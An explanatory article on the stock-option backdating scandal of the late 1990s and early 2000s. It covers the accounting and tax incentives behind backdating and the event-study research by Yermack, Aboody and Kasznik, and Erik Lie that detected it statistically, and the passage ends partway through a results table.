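# The stock-option backdating scandal and its statistical detection

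## Stock options, grant dates and what a low grant price was worth

Stock-option backdating is the practice of recording a grant of stock options under a date earlier than the day the company decided to make it, normally a day when the share price was lower. Many US companies did this in the 1990s and early 2000s, for executives and often for other staff, and outsiders had almost no way of noticing. Finance professors eventually detected it from share prices, which on average fell before the recorded dates and rose after them, a pattern that would be hard to explain if the dates were genuine. The press began covering the story in March 2006. By that September the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates company disclosure, was investigating more than 100 companies, according to its chairman, Christopher Cox, in *Testimony Concerning Options Backdating* (2006).

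An earlier date was worth having because of a convention about how companies priced options.

### How an option grant works

A stock option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If the share later trades above that price, the holder can buy at the exercise price, sell at the market price and keep the difference. If it never does, the option expires worthless. Executive options usually take a year or more to vest, or become usable, and most expire after exactly ten years, according to *Testimony of Erik Lie* (2006), which the finance professor wrote for the US Senate. The exercise price generally stays the same throughout, so the choice of one day's price can affect the option's value for ten years.

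Options became a large part of executive pay between 1994 and 2001. Heron, Lie and Perry (2007), in *On the Use (and Abuse) of Stock Option Grants*, report that the median value of a chief executive's yearly option grants rose from $245,000 to just over $1 million over those years, while median salary rose from $454,000 to $578,000.

Shareholders vote on an option plan, which limits how many options the company may award and sets out how to price them. The board of directors then usually delegates the plan to its compensation committee, a small group of directors who decide the size and timing of each grant. Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, gave several reasons to think that executives also influenced these decisions: they often proposed the terms that the committee then ratified, some had close friends on the committee, and they might affect when it met. Scheduled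 grants fall on about the same date each year, which leaves little room to choose the date, but most executive grants were unscheduled.

The grant date is the day a company records as the date it awarded the option, and the exercise price normally equals the share price on that day. An option is "at the money" when its exercise price equals the current share price and "in the money" when its exercise price is lower. An option that is in the money when granted gives its holder a paper gain from the start.

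On paper, companies almost never granted options priced below the market. Bernile and Jarrell (2009), in *The impact of the options backdating scandal on shareholders*, cite a count by the economists Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy in which 94% of 1998 grants to chief executives of S&P 500 companies were at the money. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, used a stricter test and found that about 69% of 6,104 grants from 2002 to 2004 exactly matched the closing price on the grant date or the day before. Another 17% came within 2% of the market price. Some of those probably came from companies that used the average of the day's high and low instead of the close.

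### Why companies granted at the money

The accounting rule was the oldest of the reasons. From 1972, Accounting Principles Board Opinion No. 25 (APB 25) had companies measure the cost of an option by its "intrinsic value", meaning how far it was in the money:

$$\text{expense} = N \times \max(P - K,\ 0)$$

Here $N$ is the number of options, $K$ is the exercise price and $P$ is the share price on the "measurement date". The SEC's *Letter from Chief Accountant to Lawrence Salva, Chairman, Committee on Corporate Reporting* (2006) explains that this is the first day on which both the number of shares for the individual employee and the exercise price are known. The company then spread the expense over the vesting period.

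For an at-the-money option $P - K$ is zero, so the expense is zero, even though a ten-year right to buy at today's price clearly has value. A company could therefore grant very valuable options without affecting its reported profit. A 1995 standard encouraged companies to record the options' fair value as an expense instead, but it let them stay with APB 25 if they gave the fair-value figures in a footnote, and most did. A fair-value expense became mandatory for all companies only with the 2006 fiscal year.

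In 1993, tax law gave companies a second reason to avoid granting options priced below the market. Section 162(m) of the Internal Revenue Code stops a company from deducting more than $1 million a year of pay for each of its top executives, unless the pay depends on performance. Tax Notes' *Proposed Regs Clarifying Per-Employee Limitation for Highly Compensated Employees* lists three conditions for options to escape the limit: the compensation committee makes the grant, the plan caps the number of shares per employee, and the employee can gain only from a rise in the share price after the grant date. An option with an exercise price below the market price fails the last condition, and according to a Treasury text reproduced in Tax Notes, none of the pay from it counts as performance-based. Congress had meant the limit to slow the growth of executive pay. Cox, who was a member of Congress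 at the time, later gave it "pride of place in the Museum of Unintended Consequences".

Stock-option plans typically promised shareholders that the exercise price would be the share price on the day of the award or the day before, according to *The Perfect Payday* (2006), the Wall Street Journal article by Charles Forelle and James Bandler that made backdating a public scandal. The promise was meant to ensure that executives received at-the-money options, from which they would gain only if the share price rose.

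Of the three, the tax rule probably explains the least about the convention's origin. Bernile and Jarrell point out that companies were already avoiding in-the-money grants in the 1980s, before section 162(m) existed. The rule did make openly discounted options more expensive from 1993 on.

Lie asked Paul Dorf, a pay consultant, why a committee that wanted to pay an executive more would not simply award more options or discount them openly. Dorf answered that past awards and industry norms often determined the number of options, that the plan capped it, and that shareholders disliked the dilution from large grants. He added that a discount meant a charge to earnings and that shareholders opposed the idea. A backdated grant avoided all of these objections, as long as nobody outside the company found out.

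### What an earlier date was worth

Forelle and Bandler give the example of an executive who receives 100,000 options on a day when the share price is $30, and exercises them after it has reached $50. The profit is $20 per option, or $2 million. If the grant date had been a month earlier, when the share price was $20, the profit would have been $30 per option, or $3 million, which is $1 million more.

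Suppose the committee chose the grant date on a day when the share price was $30, but recorded an earlier date, when the price was $20. The executive's options are $10 in the money, but they appear in the company's records as at the money because the exercise price equals the share price on the recorded date.

Under APB 25 the company should have booked

$$100{,}000 \times (\$30 - \$20) = \$1{,}000{,}000,$$

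or $250,000 a year if the options vested evenly over four years. It booked nothing. The date on the documents made no difference to what it owed: the SEC's chief accountant wrote that the measurement date cannot come before the day on which someone actually settles the terms and the recipient, whatever earlier date the papers carry.

The table compares three ways of recording a grant that the committee approved on the day the stock price was $30. The tax column is based on three assumptions: section 162(m) covers the executive, salary has already used up the $1 million limit, and the at-the-money grant meets the other conditions.

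| Recorded terms | Executive's gain at $50 | Expense under APB 25 | Company's tax deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30, true date | $2 million | None | $2 million |
| $20, true date, open discount | $3 million | $1 million | None |
| $20, date one month earlier | $3 million | None booked; $1 million owed | $3 million claimed; none allowed |

A backdated grant combines the executive's gain from the second row with the accounting treatment from the first, and its tax deduction is larger than in either row. The tax effects would matter much less without the $1 million limit. When an executive exercises an ordinary option, the executive pays income tax on the gain and the company deducts the same amount. Heron and Lie note that if both face the same tax rate, the tax effects of a lower exercise price cancel out.

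Backdating also damaged the incentive that options were supposed to provide. If the share price fell from $30 to $26 after the decision, an executive with correctly dated options would gain nothing, but the backdated options would still pay $600,000.

### Backdating, well-timed grants and open discounts

Two other practices, often discussed together with backdating, also raise the value of a grant. Spring-loading means granting options shortly before releasing good news that insiders already know. Bullet-dodging means delaying a grant until bad news has come out and lowered the share price. A company can get a similar result by timing the news instead of the grant, for instance by delaying the announcement of a share repurchase until after a grant.

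All of these differ from backdating in that the recorded date is true, which matters a great deal legally. The company made the award on that day, at that day's market price. They also take some foresight, since somebody has to know what the news is and guess correctly how investors will react, while backdating takes only a list of past prices.

Because the date was true, APB 25 produced no expense for a spring-loaded grant. The SEC's chief accountant said in 2006 that companies had to use the unadjusted market price, even if insiders knew that it was about to rise. (The agency's staff has since tightened this. Under guidance from 2021, companies measuring the cost of such awards must consider the effect that the unreleased information will have, according to the SEC.)

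Whether spring-loading was lawful remained in dispute. In 2006, Lie described the disagreement as being about who is harmed. In ordinary insider trading, one party to the trade knows something the other does not. With a spring-loaded grant, the board and the executive may both know the news, so on one view nobody is exploited. On the other view, the victims are the shareholders, who pay for the option without knowing the news. In 2007, a Delaware court held that spring-loading can breach directors' duties, though it found spring-loading a harder question than backdating, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Options Backdating Update*.

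A company could legally grant options at $20 when its shares traded at $30, provided that its plan allowed the discount, it told shareholders, and it booked the expense. Even using an earlier grant date could be lawful in principle. *Backdated Stock Options* (Moellenberndt and Martin, 2007) lists five conditions: the board authorises the earlier date, nobody forges documents, the company clearly informs shareholders, its financial and proxy statements disclose the effect, and its tax returns reflect it. But a company that met all five would in effect have granted openly discounted options, and the earlier date would have brought no accounting or tax advantage, so it is hard to see why a company would have used one.

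The unlawful part was the false record and what followed from it. Cox told the Senate that the typical case broke disclosure rules, accounting rules and tax law together. According to Heron and colleagues, the SEC and the Justice Department similarly held that the fraud lay in hiding the practice from shareholders and misstating the accounts. The Delaware judge, Chancellor Chandler, defined backdating as issuing options on one date while fraudulently documenting another, and called misstating the date "a fundamental, incontrovertible lie".

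Lie had been more cautious in 2004, writing that retroactive dating seemed fraudulent but did not clearly violate the option plans. The plans Lie had read set the exercise price at the market price on the grant date, but they did not rule out a grant date earlier than the decision to grant the options. That may have been a fair reading of the plans, but the accounts would still have been wrong, because the expense under APB 25 depended on when the company settled the terms.

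The same principle protected companies that were merely slow with their paperwork. Suppose a committee settles every recipient, number and price on 1 June, and the staff finish the documents on 10 June. If the terms were final on 1 June, the SEC's chief accountant saw no accounting consequence in a short delay. But if the company had a habit of dropping awards or lowering exercise prices while the paperwork was pending, its terms were not final until the paperwork was complete, and the later date applied to all its awards, including those it never changed.

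### Months in which to choose a date

A false grant date is useful only if no earlier filing can contradict it, and before August 2002 the reporting rules often allowed long delays. The SEC's notice in the Federal Register (2002) sets out the old deadlines. Insiders normally reported changes in their holdings on Form 4, within ten days after the end of the calendar month. But they could often report option grants from their own company on Form 5, which was due 45 days after the end of the company's fiscal year.

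If a company's fiscal year ended on 31 December, an executive could report an option dated 2 January 2001 on Form 5 as late as 14 February 2002, more than thirteen months later. A committee that met on 30 November 2001 could therefore look back over eleven months of closing prices, date the option to the lowest, and still leave the executive plenty of time to file. Form 4 had a shorter deadline, but a committee that met on 9 December could still date an option as early as 1 November, and the executive could report it by the 10 December deadline.

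Shareholders could also look at the proxy statement, which companies send out before the annual shareholders' meeting. It typically came about three months after the fiscal year ended, and it did not have to give grant dates. To build a sample, Lie had to infer grant dates from the options' expiry dates, assuming that each option ran for a whole number of years, and then search the neighbouring days for a closing price that matched the exercise price.

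The filing lag is the time between the recorded grant date and the day the SEC receives the report. Since 29 August 2002, the two-day rule has required executives to report grants within two business days, which removed most of the opportunity to backdate them.

### Abnormal and predicted returns

An outsider checking a grant could see the recorded date, the exercise price and the history of the share price, but not when the committee had actually decided. The statistical tests therefore measure how the share price moved in the days around the recorded date, after separating movements specific to the company from those of the market.

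The predicted return is the part of a share's return that a market model attributes to movements of the whole market. The abnormal return is what remains:

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - \hat{R}_{it}$$

where $R_{it}$ is the actual return of share $i$ on day $t$ and $\hat{R}_{it}$ is the predicted return. Lie took the predictions from a model by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French:

$$\hat{R}_{it} = R_{ft} + a_i + b_i(R_{mt} - R_{ft}) + s_i\,SMB_t + h_i\,HML_t$$

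$R_{ft}$ is the return on a safe investment and $R_{mt}$ is the return on the whole stock market. $SMB_t$ is the return of small companies minus that of large ones, and $HML_t$ is the return of companies with a high book value relative to their market value minus that of companies with a low one. The coefficients $a_i$, $b_i$, $s_i$ and $h_i$ describe how the share usually behaves. Lie estimated them over the year ending 50 days before the grant, so the unusual days around the grant do not affect them.

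For example, suppose the predicted return depends only on the market and $b_i$ is 1.2, so the share tends to move 1.2 times as far as the market. On the day before the grant date, the market falls by 1% and the share by 3%. The predicted return is −1.2% and the abnormal return is −3% − (−1.2%) = −1.8%. On the day after the grant date, the market rises by 1% and the share by 3.5%, so the predicted return is 1.2% and the abnormal return is 2.3%.

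One grant with numbers like these means very little, because share prices move for many reasons. Researchers therefore line up thousands of grants by grant date, which they call day 0, and average the abnormal returns across grants on day −1, day +1 and so on. Adding up the daily averages gives the cumulative abnormal return. If the grant dates had nothing to do with the share price, unrelated ups and downs would mostly cancel and the cumulative return would stay near zero.

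Predicted returns are normally a little above zero because stock markets tend to rise, so Lie compared them with the predicted returns of the same companies around randomly drawn dates. Separating the two kinds of return matters because executives often know what their own company is about to announce and could time a grant accordingly, but they are much less likely to know where the whole market will go next week.

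## 1995–2001: researchers see prices rise after grants and suspect well-timed news

Heron and colleagues credit David Yermack, a finance professor at New York University, with the first study of share prices around option grants. According to Buell's 1999 article for Stanford's business school, the SEC began requiring more detail about top executives' pay in 1992, and proxy statements started to give each option's expiry date. This made the study possible because researchers could work back from the expiry date to the grant date.

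### Yermack: grants before good news

Yermack (1997), in *Good Timing*, examined 620 grants that chief executives of Fortune 500 companies received between 1992 and 1994. Over the 50 trading days after a grant, the company's shares beat the market by more than 2% on average. Returns before the grant were normal. *Secret Compensation* (Anabtawi, 2004), a law-review survey of this research, reports that the gain later levelled off but did not reverse. A rise that faded within weeks would have been worth little to executives, who usually had to wait at least a year before exercising their options.

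Yermack concluded that chief executives influenced the timing of their own grants and received them shortly before good news, a practice now called spring-loading. Anabtawi gives a hypothetical example. A chief executive knows that the US drug regulator has decided to approve the company's new drug, and persuades the compensation committee to grant 400,000 options at $50 before the company announces the approval. The announcement lifts the share price to $70, which puts the options $8 million in the money.

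Yermack also found that the pattern of companies' quarterly earnings announcements was consistent with grants being made just before good news. The price rise after grants was larger at companies where the chief executive had more influence over the body that awarded the options.

Yermack also separated predictable grants from unpredictable ones. A grant counted as predictable if the company made one in each of the two fiscal years, eleven to thirteen months apart. Prices rose after both kinds, but more after the unpredictable ones. Anabtawi inferred that executives timed both grants and news, and that timing grants worked better. In a draft of *Good Timing*, Yermack (1996) had rejected the idea that executives timed the news. The rise after predictable grants does not settle whether they did, because a company could shift a grant by several weeks and still make it eleven to thirteen months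 after the last one.

Traders were unlikely to have pushed up the price by buying shares when they learned of a grant, because the grants stayed secret for many months, as Yermack (1995) pointed out in the first version of *Good Timing*, and trading volume did not increase around the grant dates. Yermack thought it unlikely that boards timed the grants on purpose, to reward the chief executive for the good news or to strengthen the incentive, because this was legally doubtful and a blunt way to motivate anyone, and because companies showed no sign of aiming for an optimal exercise price.

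The argument can be set out in steps:

1. The exercise price equals the share price on the grant date, so an executive gains if the price rises soon afterwards.
2. Share prices did rise unusually fast after grants, and the earnings announcements fitted a run of good news.
3. Outsiders did not know about the grants, so the grants did not cause the rise.
4. Executives know what their company will soon announce, and the rise was larger where they had more say over the grant.
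5. Therefore executives arranged to receive options shortly before good news.

An executive who expects good news gains from an immediate grant whatever the share price did in the previous month, so the argument does not require prices to fall before the grant.

### Aboody and Kasznik: news around fixed dates

David Aboody of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Ron Kasznik of Stanford asked what an executive could do if the grant date was fixed. The executive could still decide when to publish some of the company's news. Delaying good news until after the grant, or releasing bad news before it, would keep the exercise price down.

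Aboody and Kasznik (2000), in *CEO stock option awards and the timing of corporate voluntary disclosures*, tested this on 2,039 grants that 572 companies with fixed schedules made to their chief executives from 1992 to 1996. They counted a grant as scheduled if it fell within one week of the anniversary of the previous year's grant. According to Lie, their main result was an average abnormal return of almost 2% in the 30 days after the grant, with no abnormal return distinguishable from zero before it.

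They also found that analysts' forecast revisions and the companies' own earnings forecasts followed a different pattern around grants than at other times at the same companies. Companies were more likely to disclose bad news before a grant and tended to keep good news until afterwards. The rewards were moderate. Buell reports their estimate that each dollar off the exercise price added about 68 cents to the value of an option, less than a dollar because the option may never be worth exercising. For an average grant of 65,000 options, each dollar off was therefore worth about $44,200.

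Aboody and Kasznik studied grants whose dates the company had fixed in advance, so nobody had chosen the dates to suit the share price. Prices still rose after these grants. Executives control voluntary announcements, and these tended to come in the order that benefited them, with bad news before the grant and good news after it. Aboody and Kasznik concluded that executives had timed the news around the grants.

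On average, share prices were flat before the grants and rose afterward, which fits companies delaying good news better than rushing out bad news. If they had mainly rushed out bad news, prices should have fallen before the grants.

Aboody and Kasznik then repeated their tests on 1,402 unscheduled grants. According to Anabtawi, prices fell just before these grants and rose just after them, both significantly, but nothing indicated that companies had timed their disclosures to cause this. Aboody and Kasznik inferred that companies with no fixed schedule had timed the grant instead of the news, as Yermack had argued. In retrospect, the price reversal at the grant date was the most suggestive result of the period.

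### Chauvin and Shenoy: falls before the grant

In *Stock price decreases prior to executive stock option grants* (2001), Keith Chauvin and Catherine Shenoy reported nearly the opposite of what Yermack had found. They studied 783 grants to chief executives and found a statistically significant abnormal fall in share prices in the ten days before the grant. Lie, who dates the sample to 1981 to 1992, adds that they found little evidence of a rise afterwards.

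Executives benefit from a low share price on the day they are granted options, because that price usually becomes the exercise price. They also have inside information and some control over when the market receives it. Because prices fell just before grants, the researchers argued that executives were managing the flow of information to reduce the exercise price, and could profit from this without insider trading.

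The missing rebound fits the early release of real bad news better than the release of misleadingly pessimistic news. The price should have recovered from misleading news once investors learned more. Releasing real bad news a little early would have lowered the price without a later rebound, and the executive would still have gained from the lower exercise price. The falls were also larger for scheduled grants than for the sample as a whole, which favours the explanation that executives timed news around grants rather than grants around news.

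The disagreement with Yermack is hard to weigh because Chauvin and Shenoy used a different market index, as Anabtawi notes, and a different kind of source. Yermack, Aboody and Kasznik took their grant data from annual proxy statements, whereas Chauvin and Shenoy used reports that companies filed late, after the reporting rules changed in May 1991. Lie points out that this may have biased the sample, since the grants that companies chose to report so late may not have been typical.

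### The premise they shared

All three arguments also depend on the assumption that the company made the award on the recorded grant date. Yermack needs it because an executive who exploits coming news must act before the news arrives. In the other two studies, executives arrange announcements around the grant date, which they can do only if the date is already set.

It was natural to assume that grant dates were genuine. Anabtawi's 2004 review of the evidence stated as background that companies granted most options as of the day they made the decision, at that day's share price. According to Fox, in *Which options sins are committed most?*, Kasznik found it hard to believe even after the scandal broke that so many companies and executives had committed outright accounting and tax fraud. He thought they might have preferred the less risky practices of spring-loading and bullet-dodging.

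If the recorded grant dates were not the real ones, backdating, which Lie proposed in 2004, could also explain most of the evidence. A date chosen because the price was low will tend to have bad news before it and good news after it, even if nobody timed the news. Yermack's earnings pattern could therefore arise without any foresight. The larger price rise under influential chief executives doesn't settle the question either, because an executive who can persuade a committee to meet early can probably also persuade it to record a convenient date.

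The same ambiguity affected research on repricing, in which a company lowers the exercise price of existing options after its shares have fallen. Anabtawi describes a study by Sandra Callaghan and colleagues of 236 repricings from 1992 to 1997. Share prices fell for months before the repricing dates and rose afterwards, so the dates were close to the low point. The researchers doubted that this was chance and thought managers had timed the repricings well. But companies would have produced the same pattern by looking back and picking the date with the lowest price.

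The assumption that the grant dates were true also made the findings seem less serious. At worst, it seemed, researchers had discovered a use of inside information whose legal status was unclear. Kasznik called it "a gray area" in 1999. In 2004, Anabtawi wrote that both regulators and practising lawyers had overlooked the question of insider trading in option grants.

### Why the data could not separate the explanations

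The researchers had no independent evidence of when a committee had approved a grant. They mostly calculated grant dates from the expiry dates in proxy statements, which were published months later. If a company had moved the grant date, the expiry date would normally have moved with it, and the researchers would have calculated the false date. They could therefore determine only the date that the company had recorded, although Buell's article says that the new rules let them determine the "exact date" of a grant.

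Lie notes that researchers cannot tell from abnormal returns whether someone chose a grant date in advance or in retrospect, since either method places the grant before a price rise. More precise measurements of those returns would not have distinguished the two.

The samples were also small for anything beyond detecting an average effect. Suppose that a share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per day. If the days and the grants are independent, the average cumulative return over $T$ days and $n$ grants has a standard error of

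$$SE = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 2\%$ and $T = 50$, Yermack's 620 grants give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a rise of more than 2% is unlikely to be chance. For a subgroup of 100 grants, however, the standard error is 1.4 points, and a rise of that size could easily be noise. Comparing different kinds of grant, or detecting a small part of the return that came from the whole market, required far more data.

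Finally, the price pattern around grants was weaker in those years. When Lie later examined grants from 1992 to 2002, the 113 unscheduled ones from 1992 to 1994 showed only a vague pattern, while those from the last four years showed a very strong one. This may be why Yermack saw no fall before grants and Chauvin and Shenoy saw little rise after them. Always choosing the lowest price in a period would produce both a fall before the grant date and a rise after it. A gentle rise over ten weeks, with no fall before it, looked much more like the work of an executive who knew about next quarter's earnings.

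### How much room a one-week window leaves

Aboody and Kasznik had tried to rule out any choice of date by using only scheduled grants. But they could not see the schedules, so they inferred them from the recorded dates. If a company granted options on 10 May one year, any grant from 3 to 17 May the next year counted as scheduled. That fifteen-day window still left the company ten or eleven closing prices to choose from.

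For a share that moves at random with a standard deviation of 2% a day, the lowest of eleven consecutive closing prices is on average about 4% below the last one. If companies had set half the grant dates in a sample by looking back at the end of such a window and picking the day with the lowest price, and had chosen the other half without regard to price, the average rise after the recorded date would be about 2%, close to what Aboody and Kasznik found.

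Some grants may also have landed in the window by coincidence. Heron and Lie note that a grant made at about the same time of year as the last one was not necessarily planned for that day. They report that the pattern was no longer discernible when Lie counted grants as scheduled only if they fell within one day of the previous grant's anniversary.

This weakens Aboody and Kasznik's inference from prices but does not rule out their explanation. If companies had chosen the lowest price in hindsight, prices should have fallen before the grant as well as risen after it, but the scheduled grants in their study showed no such fall. Their evidence on announcements is even harder to explain by hindsight alone. Companies had more freedom to choose the dates of unscheduled grants, so if picking low prices had produced the pattern in the news, it should have been at least as clear around those grants.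 Aboody and Kasznik found no sign of timed disclosure there. Some executives probably did time the news, and *CEOs profit from issuing negative news releases ahead of stock option grant* (Roddel, 2019) describes later research that found the same behaviour.

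## 2004–2005: Erik Lie's test for dates chosen in hindsight

After years of research on share buybacks, Erik Lie switched to executive pay and tried to show that options lead executives to take more risks, for instance by borrowing more. According to Stecklow (2006), in *Options Study Becomes Required Reading*, he could not find the effect. But he had also looked at share prices around the grants, as Yermack had done for the early 1990s. Grants repeatedly came just after a dip in the price, and this pattern was far stronger in the more recent data. Lie (2025), in *Twenty years ago, my research exposed one of the biggest corporate scandals*, recalled that it looked as if executives had a crystal ball.

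Lie's paper, published in *Management Science* in 2005, offered backdating as a more mundane explanation. Yermack told Stecklow that he did not believe it at first because "the whole idea was so sinister".

### Finding the recorded dates

Lie took his sample of option grants from ExecuComp, a Standard & Poor's database of executive pay drawn from the proxy statements of more than 2,000 large companies. It listed 11,949 grants to chief executives in fiscal years 1992 to 2002. He removed repricings, "reloads" (new options that replace ones the executive has just exercised) and grants with missing data, which left 11,249.

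He then had to find each grant's exact date. Suppose a proxy statement for the 1999 fiscal year lists an option that expires on 14 June 2009 and has an exercise price of $24.50. If the option runs for a whole number of years, the company must have dated it around 14 June 1999. Lie would compare the exercise price with the closing prices from two days before that date to two days after. If the share closed at $25.10 on 14 June and at $24.50 on 15 June, he would take 15 June as the grant date.

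This worked for 5,977 grants, a little over half. Lie was unsure why the others failed. Some companies may not have used the closing price, some inferred dates may have been more than two days off, and he found several mistakes in the database's adjustments for share splits. The grants with uncertain dates showed the same price pattern, but weaker, as one would expect if the dates were slightly wrong.

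Lie first sorted the grants using Aboody and Kasznik's one-week rule for scheduled grants, which gave 1,426 scheduled and 1,668 unscheduled grants. He could not classify the other 2,883 because he had no information about the year before. The companies that made these grants resembled those that made unscheduled grants, so he assumed that most of them were also unscheduled and used them as a second sample to check his results.

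### A fall and a rise

In the 30 trading days before an unscheduled grant, the average abnormal return was about −3%, most of it in the last ten days. The average abnormal return was 2% in the first ten days after the grant and almost another 2% in the next twenty. For scheduled grants, it was roughly −1% before the grant and roughly 1% after.

Abnormal returns changed from negative to positive immediately after the recorded grant date. Heron and Lie later published daily figures for 1,647 of these grants, dated between January 2000 and August 2002. The average abnormal return was negative on each of the five days before the grant and on the grant date, when it was −0.80%. It was 1.26% the next day and stayed positive on each of the four days after that.

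Lie found that the pattern was faint in the early years, roughly intermediate from 1995 to 1998, and strong from 1999 to 2002. The unclassified grants followed the same order. Yermack's 1997 article evidently had not deterred executives from timing grants. Lie concluded that they had become better at it or more aggressive about it.

Part of the increase may have come from wider swings in share prices around 2000, because the same habit of picking low prices produces a deeper dip when prices are more volatile. Heron and Lie made this point about small and large companies, and it applies equally to comparisons of calm and turbulent years.

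### Why hindsight produces a V

Suppose a committee decides on day 20 to award options and looks back over these invented closing prices, in dollars:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| **Day** | **11** | **12** | **13** | **14** | **15** | **16** | **17** | **18** | **19** | **20** |
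| **Price** | 47.9 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 49.2 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 50.4 | 50.0 |

The share price ends where it began, so there is no trend over the period. The committee backdates the grant to day 10, when the price was lowest. A researcher who later examines prices around that date sees a fall of 6.4% before it and a rise of 6.8% after it. On the day of the decision, the options are $3.20 in the money.

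Another company's prices will look different, but if it also picks the lowest of the last 20 days, its recorded date will also have higher prices on either side. When the researcher averages many such grants, the unrelated ups and downs cancel, but the low points remain because they all fall on day 0. The average therefore forms a V with its lowest point at the recorded date.

If a share price moves at random with a standard deviation of 2% a day, the lowest of 20 consecutive closing prices is on average about 6% below both the first and the last. If companies dated half of their grants at such a low and the other half without regard to price, the average share price would fall by about 3% before the grant date and rise by about 3% after it. Lie found changes close to these, though companies that looked back further could have produced the same average with fewer backdated grants.

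Without hindsight, the executive would have to recognise on day 10 that the price had hit its low point. The price had also reached a new low on days 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and a grant on any of those days would have been too early. Even a perfect forecaster could do no better than day 10, and every mistake would make the average V shallower.

An executive's advance knowledge of good news could explain only the right side of the V, the rise in the stock price after the grant. Timing the grant to follow a fall would also have required the executive to foresee the fall and postpone the grant, or to judge correctly that investors had overreacted to bad news. The compensation committee would then have had to approve the grant at just the right time, and Lie called such collective skill "uncanny".

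Three pay experts told Lie that they knew of grants dated before the decision to make them. One said the company had usually promised the options earlier, in an employment agreement or in connection with a stock market listing, and formally granted them later. Another had sat on a large company's compensation committee, which once or twice had to ratify awards with past dates that staff had already decided on "internally". Companies could therefore backdate grants in practice, but the experts did not say that anyone had chosen a date for its low share price.

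Lie also pointed to a recent mutual fund scandal, in which some funds had let hedge funds trade at the day's closing price long after the market closed, when news had already made that price out of date. Backdated options gave executives the same advantage, with weeks or months of hindsight.

### Using the whole market as a test

Abnormal returns could not separate hindsight from foresight, so Lie turned to predicted returns, which reflect market movements that executives were unlikely to foresee. If executives time grants by company news, abnormal returns will show a pattern and predicted returns will look normal. But someone who picks a date from a list of old prices will choose a low price whatever caused it. Suppose a $100 share falls by $5 over two days, $2 because the market fell and $3 because of a disappointing product, and then recovers. A committee choosing the date afterward will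 pick the low day to get the full $5 reduction. Some of the days chosen this way will be low points for the market too, so predicted returns will be low before the recorded dates and high after them.

A little mathematics gives a sense of the size. Let $\sigma_m^2$ be the part of a share's daily variance that comes from the market and $\sigma_c^2$ the part that comes from the company. If returns are normally distributed and the choice of date depends only on the share price, the market's expected share of the V is

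$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_c^2}.$$

If the market accounts for a fifth of the variance, a 6% fall before the recorded date consists of 1.2 points of predicted return and 4.8 points of abnormal return. If executives foresaw only company news, the predicted return would be zero. The effect Lie was looking for was therefore much smaller than the pattern in abnormal returns, which is one reason he needed so many grants.

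### The regression

Predicted returns vary by year and season. Grants are seasonal too, with 37% of unscheduled grants falling in December, January or February. A simple average of predicted returns around grants could therefore be misleading.

Lie compared each grant with five random control dates at the same company, drawn from one to six months before the grant or one to six months after it. For a grant dated 15 June 1999, the control dates could fall between mid-December 1998 and mid-May 1999, or between mid-July and mid-December 1999. A risk that raises or lowers the company's returns all year affects the grant and its controls alike, so it largely drops out of the comparison.

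He then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds that an observation is a real grant, and not a control date, depend on the returns around it:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + \sum_{w}\beta_w\,AR_w + \sum_{w}\gamma_w\,PR_w + \text{month effects}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the observation is a real grant, $AR_w$ is the abnormal return over a window of days $w$, and $PR_w$ is the predicted return over the same window. Eight windows cover the period from 30 days before to 30 days after the observation's date. The month effects are dummy variables that equal one in a given calendar month and zero otherwise, and they control for seasonal patterns.

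If executives foresaw only company news, the coefficient on predicted returns, $\gamma_w$, should be about zero in every window. For unscheduled grants, it was −3.6 for the two days before the recorded date (p = 0.002) and 3.5 for the two days after (p = 0.003).

The regression measures returns as decimals, so one percentage point is 0.01. If the predicted return over the two days before a date is one point lower, the odds that the date is a real grant rise by a factor of $e^{0.036}$, or about 3.7%. A predicted return one point higher over the two days after the date raises the odds by about 3.6%. If the market component falls by 2% in the two days before a date and rises by 2% in the two days after, the odds rise by about 15%. Because one observation in six is a real grant, this raises the probability from 16.7% to about 18.8%. The effect is small for any one date, but chance alone would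 rarely produce it in a sample of this size.

Someone choosing a grant date in hindsight from a list of past prices sees only the total movement, so a one-point fall should count equally whether the market or the company caused it. The coefficients on abnormal and predicted returns should therefore be about the same. They were −2.4 and −3.6 respectively for the two days before the grant, and 5.3 and 3.5 for the two days after it. Both were about 1.5 from the sixth to the tenth day after the grant, and about 0.83 over the following twenty days. All eight coefficients on predicted returns had the sign that hindsight implies, though three were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The larger coefficient on abnormal returns just after the grant could mean that some executives did know about good news, but the gap is also small enough to be sampling error.

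The unclassified grants gave a similar result after the recorded date, with a coefficient of 4.4 on predicted returns. The coefficient before that date was −1.1, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Lie also ran the regression separately for each year. The coefficient on predicted returns in the two days after the grant was positive in eight of nine years for the unscheduled grants and in all eleven years for the unclassified ones. Only one of these yearly estimates was significant at the 1% level, but signs this consistent would be very unlikely if the true effect were zero. The result therefore did not come from a few unusual years.

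Lie also checked how often grants shared a date. Companies with the same grant date experience the same market movements, so their grants do not provide independent evidence. Lie found 576 cases in which an unscheduled grant had the same date as another, against an average of 502 in simulations with random dates. He considered the excess too small to distort his significance levels much. However, he counted only identical dates, and grants a day apart also share most of their market movements, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than his p-values imply. Hindsight would also produce some clustering, since companies looking back over the same months would find the same market lows.

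### Scheduled grants that were nearly on schedule

Lie had expected nothing unusual in predicted returns around scheduled grants, but the coefficient for the two days after them was 4.5 (p = 0.005). He suspected the one-week rule was too loose to rule out a choice of date.

He therefore separated the grants within one day of the anniversary from the rest. The table gives the coefficients for the two days on each side of the recorded date, with p-values in brackets. Judging by the number of observations, the middle column covers roughly 740 grants and the last column roughly 680.

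| | Unscheduled | Scheduled, more than a day from the anniversary | Scheduled, within a day of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return before | −2.4 (<0.001) | −1.8 (0.12) | 0.2 (0.90) |
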